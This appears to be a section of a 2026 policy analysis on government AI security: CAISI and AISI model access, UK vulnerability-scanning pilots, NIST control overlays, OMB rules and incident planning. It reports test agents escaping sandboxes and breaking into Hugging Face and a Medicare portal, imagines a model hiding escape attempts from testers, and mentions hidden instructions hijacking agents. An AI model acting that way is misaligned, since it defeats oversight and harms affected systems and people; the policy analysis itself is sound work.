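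CAISI's position is the least settled. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements last only as long as both sides want them to. The *AI Tech Stack Governance Primer* (2026), from the investment firm Paladin Capital Group, urges Congress to give CAISI a basis in law and steady funding. It would also have CAISI review AI incidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. That would bring into American AI policy the practice of investigating incidents to learn from them, separately from assigning blame, but the reviewers would need a right to see companies' logs, as crash investigators have a right to the wreckage.

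### Securing the state's own systems

Governments hold tax files, medical records and police intelligence, and citizens usually can't take their data elsewhere. They can't switch to another tax authority if they dislike its security, as they could with a bank. Governments therefore have a stronger duty to protect their systems than most companies do.

#### The UK's hardening pilots

The UK government has used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own software. Narayan told Parliament in October that two pilot programmes had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (the collections of files that make up a program) across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme.

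The tools found many vulnerabilities, but the government didn't say how serious they were, so the figures don't show how much safer the departments became. One flaw that exposes every taxpayer's file matters more than a thousand that crash an internal calendar. The Cabinet Office also calls the vulnerabilities "potential", so attackers might never have been able to exploit some of them. A better measure would be how many serious flaws an independent team still finds when it attacks the same systems afterwards.

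The pilots also used AI to secure ordinary software, which is different from securing the government's AI. Scanning the code of a benefits website won't stop a benefits chatbot from following a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter. A tool with access to the code of 18 departments is also a valuable target, because anyone who hijacked it could learn where their software is weak.

Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the US Congress that AI can be very useful for cyber security but warned that it can amplify threats to civil liberties without proper guardrails. A program that only reads source code poses little danger to those liberties, but one that searches officials' messages for signs of an attack could also reveal who has been talking to a journalist.

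#### NIST's control overlays

US federal agencies must protect their computer systems with controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, which cover matters such as who may log in and what a system must record. NIST is now writing "overlays" that select and adapt these controls for particular kinds of AI system. An agency that already applies SP 800-53 can add an overlay without starting again.

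NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) explains how the agency's staff write an overlay. They choose a typical use, such as a predictive model that runs in a supplier's cloud and receives data from the public. They use NIST's taxonomy to identify the likely attacks, and pick controls that reduce the risk. They then look for risks that the existing controls don't cover. NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely the same as those for other software.

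In April 2026 NIST planned five documents, to be finished by early 2027:

- an overview of the method (IR 8605)
- controls for predictive systems (8605A)
- controls for generative systems (8605B)
- controls for developing AI systems securely (8605C)
- controls for agents (8605D)

NIST was then drafting the overview and the volume on predictive systems, a sensible place to start because agencies have used these systems longest and understand them best. But agents can break into another department's systems, which a fraud detector can't do. An agency that adopts agents before NIST finishes the last volume will have to adapt the general controls by itself. NIST's draft profile already offers that agency some useful advice, which is to give each AI system its own identity and credentials. If an agent logs in under an employee's name, investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent or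 the employee deleted a file.

#### How US agencies use and buy AI

Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget, both from April 2025, set the basic rules for civilian agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and is strictest about "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, ongoing monitoring and human oversight. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

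This test has the same weakness as the AI Act's high-risk list, because both depend on the decision a system supports. An agent that tidies an agency's shared files makes no decisions about anyone's benefits, so it may fall outside the strictest rules. Yet it can read every file, and a hidden instruction could make it send them to an outsider.

Memorandum M-25-22 requires agencies that buy AI to use contracts to stop suppliers from training commercially available models on the government's non-public data without explicit consent, and to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. These rules can help smaller buyers too, because a company that changes its terms for a government may find it simpler to offer the same terms to everyone. Governments could use their buying power to improve security, for instance by refusing to buy a model unless its developer shares test results and gives notice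 before changing it.

#### Planning for an agent that gets in

The UK is also preparing for incidents in which an AI agent causes serious harm. The Cabinet Office warns that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. AISI and the NCSC are helping to work out who should respond. The plan will also need practical details, such as an address for urgent warnings that someone checks at weekends; OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to a public inbox.

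### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Narayan argues that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own models. The EFF puts more weight on what the companies failed to do. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) argues that some of the world's largest technology companies tested frontier systems connected to the internet without taking basic precautions, which probably would have prevented the breaches. An earlier article, *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), names stronger sandboxing (isolation of the test environment) and better monitoring as precautions.

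The evidence for monitoring is strong, since OpenAI didn't run its usual monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The case for sandboxing is more complicated, because OpenAI did isolate its tests, but the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Developers can't fix a flaw they don't know about, but they can add a second barrier in case the first one fails, so the EFF's point still holds, though less strongly.

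The two positions can be reconciled. If the companies knew what to do and didn't do it, that is a reason for outside checks. The EFF's diagnosis also implies that these checks would be easier, because an inspector doesn't need to understand a model's weights to find out whether a test machine could reach the internet, who received the alerts and how long the company kept its logs. Ordinary security auditors can do this work, and there are far more of them than people who can evaluate a frontier model.

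The EFF and the UK government disagree about how far new laws should go. The EFF wants legislators to concentrate on risks that recent incidents have demonstrated and to close gaps in existing law. The UK government wants to prepare for agents that evade human control more seriously than any has so far. Precautions that would have stopped the models of July 2026 may not stop those of 2028, which favours the UK's approach. But a law written for imagined incidents could burden companies with duties that don't address the failures that have already happened.

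Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they can't adequately control its risks. This advice wouldn't have protected Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, since the agents that entered them were being tested inside the company. To prevent similar incidents, governments have to look at what developers do before release.

### When the regulator needs the company's help

Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. AISI is now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the government would not have had to work to keep its access if that access were guaranteed. Before its powers took effect, the EU also spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model until the company agreed in June, according to *The EU can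 now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Suppose a government institute gets ten days with a new model and discovers on the eighth that the model hides its attempts to leave the test environment. The institute wants to publish this before the release, but the developer disputes the wording and asks for more time. If the institute has no legal right of access, the developer may withhold its next model should the institute publish over its objections. The institute therefore has an incentive to soften its report or keep the finding private, and outsiders would have no way to tell if it did. There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has done this.

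One advantage of voluntary access is that a developer may send engineers to the meetings instead of lawyers if it expects help from testers rather than a fine for whatever they find. AISI's technical reputation also gives companies a reason to cooperate, because its staff can find problems that the developer missed. A legal right of access works best as a fallback for when a company refuses.

The EU now has that right in law, but it still depends on developers in other ways. Its testers may need a developer's staff to explain how a model works and the developer's computers to run it. They can't easily tell whether they have received the version the developer uses internally. The strongest penalty, recalling a model, may not be a believable threat if European hospitals and banks rely on the model, because a recall would also disrupt them.

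Governments are also becoming customers of the companies they regulate. The UK plans to use "the most advanced AI technology" in its own defences, and only a few developers can supply it. A department that relies on one company's model to find flaws in its software will not welcome an investigation of that company that could interrupt the service.

A government could reduce these pressures by buying from more than one supplier and keeping the officials who buy models apart from those who investigate developers. It could also publish a list showing, for each model, whether the developer shared it with government testers or refused, and how long before release it was shared. The list would cost little and would make refusals public without the testers having to complain. It would miss any model that a developer used only internally and never mentioned. To test those, a government first needs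 a rule requiring developers to report such models.
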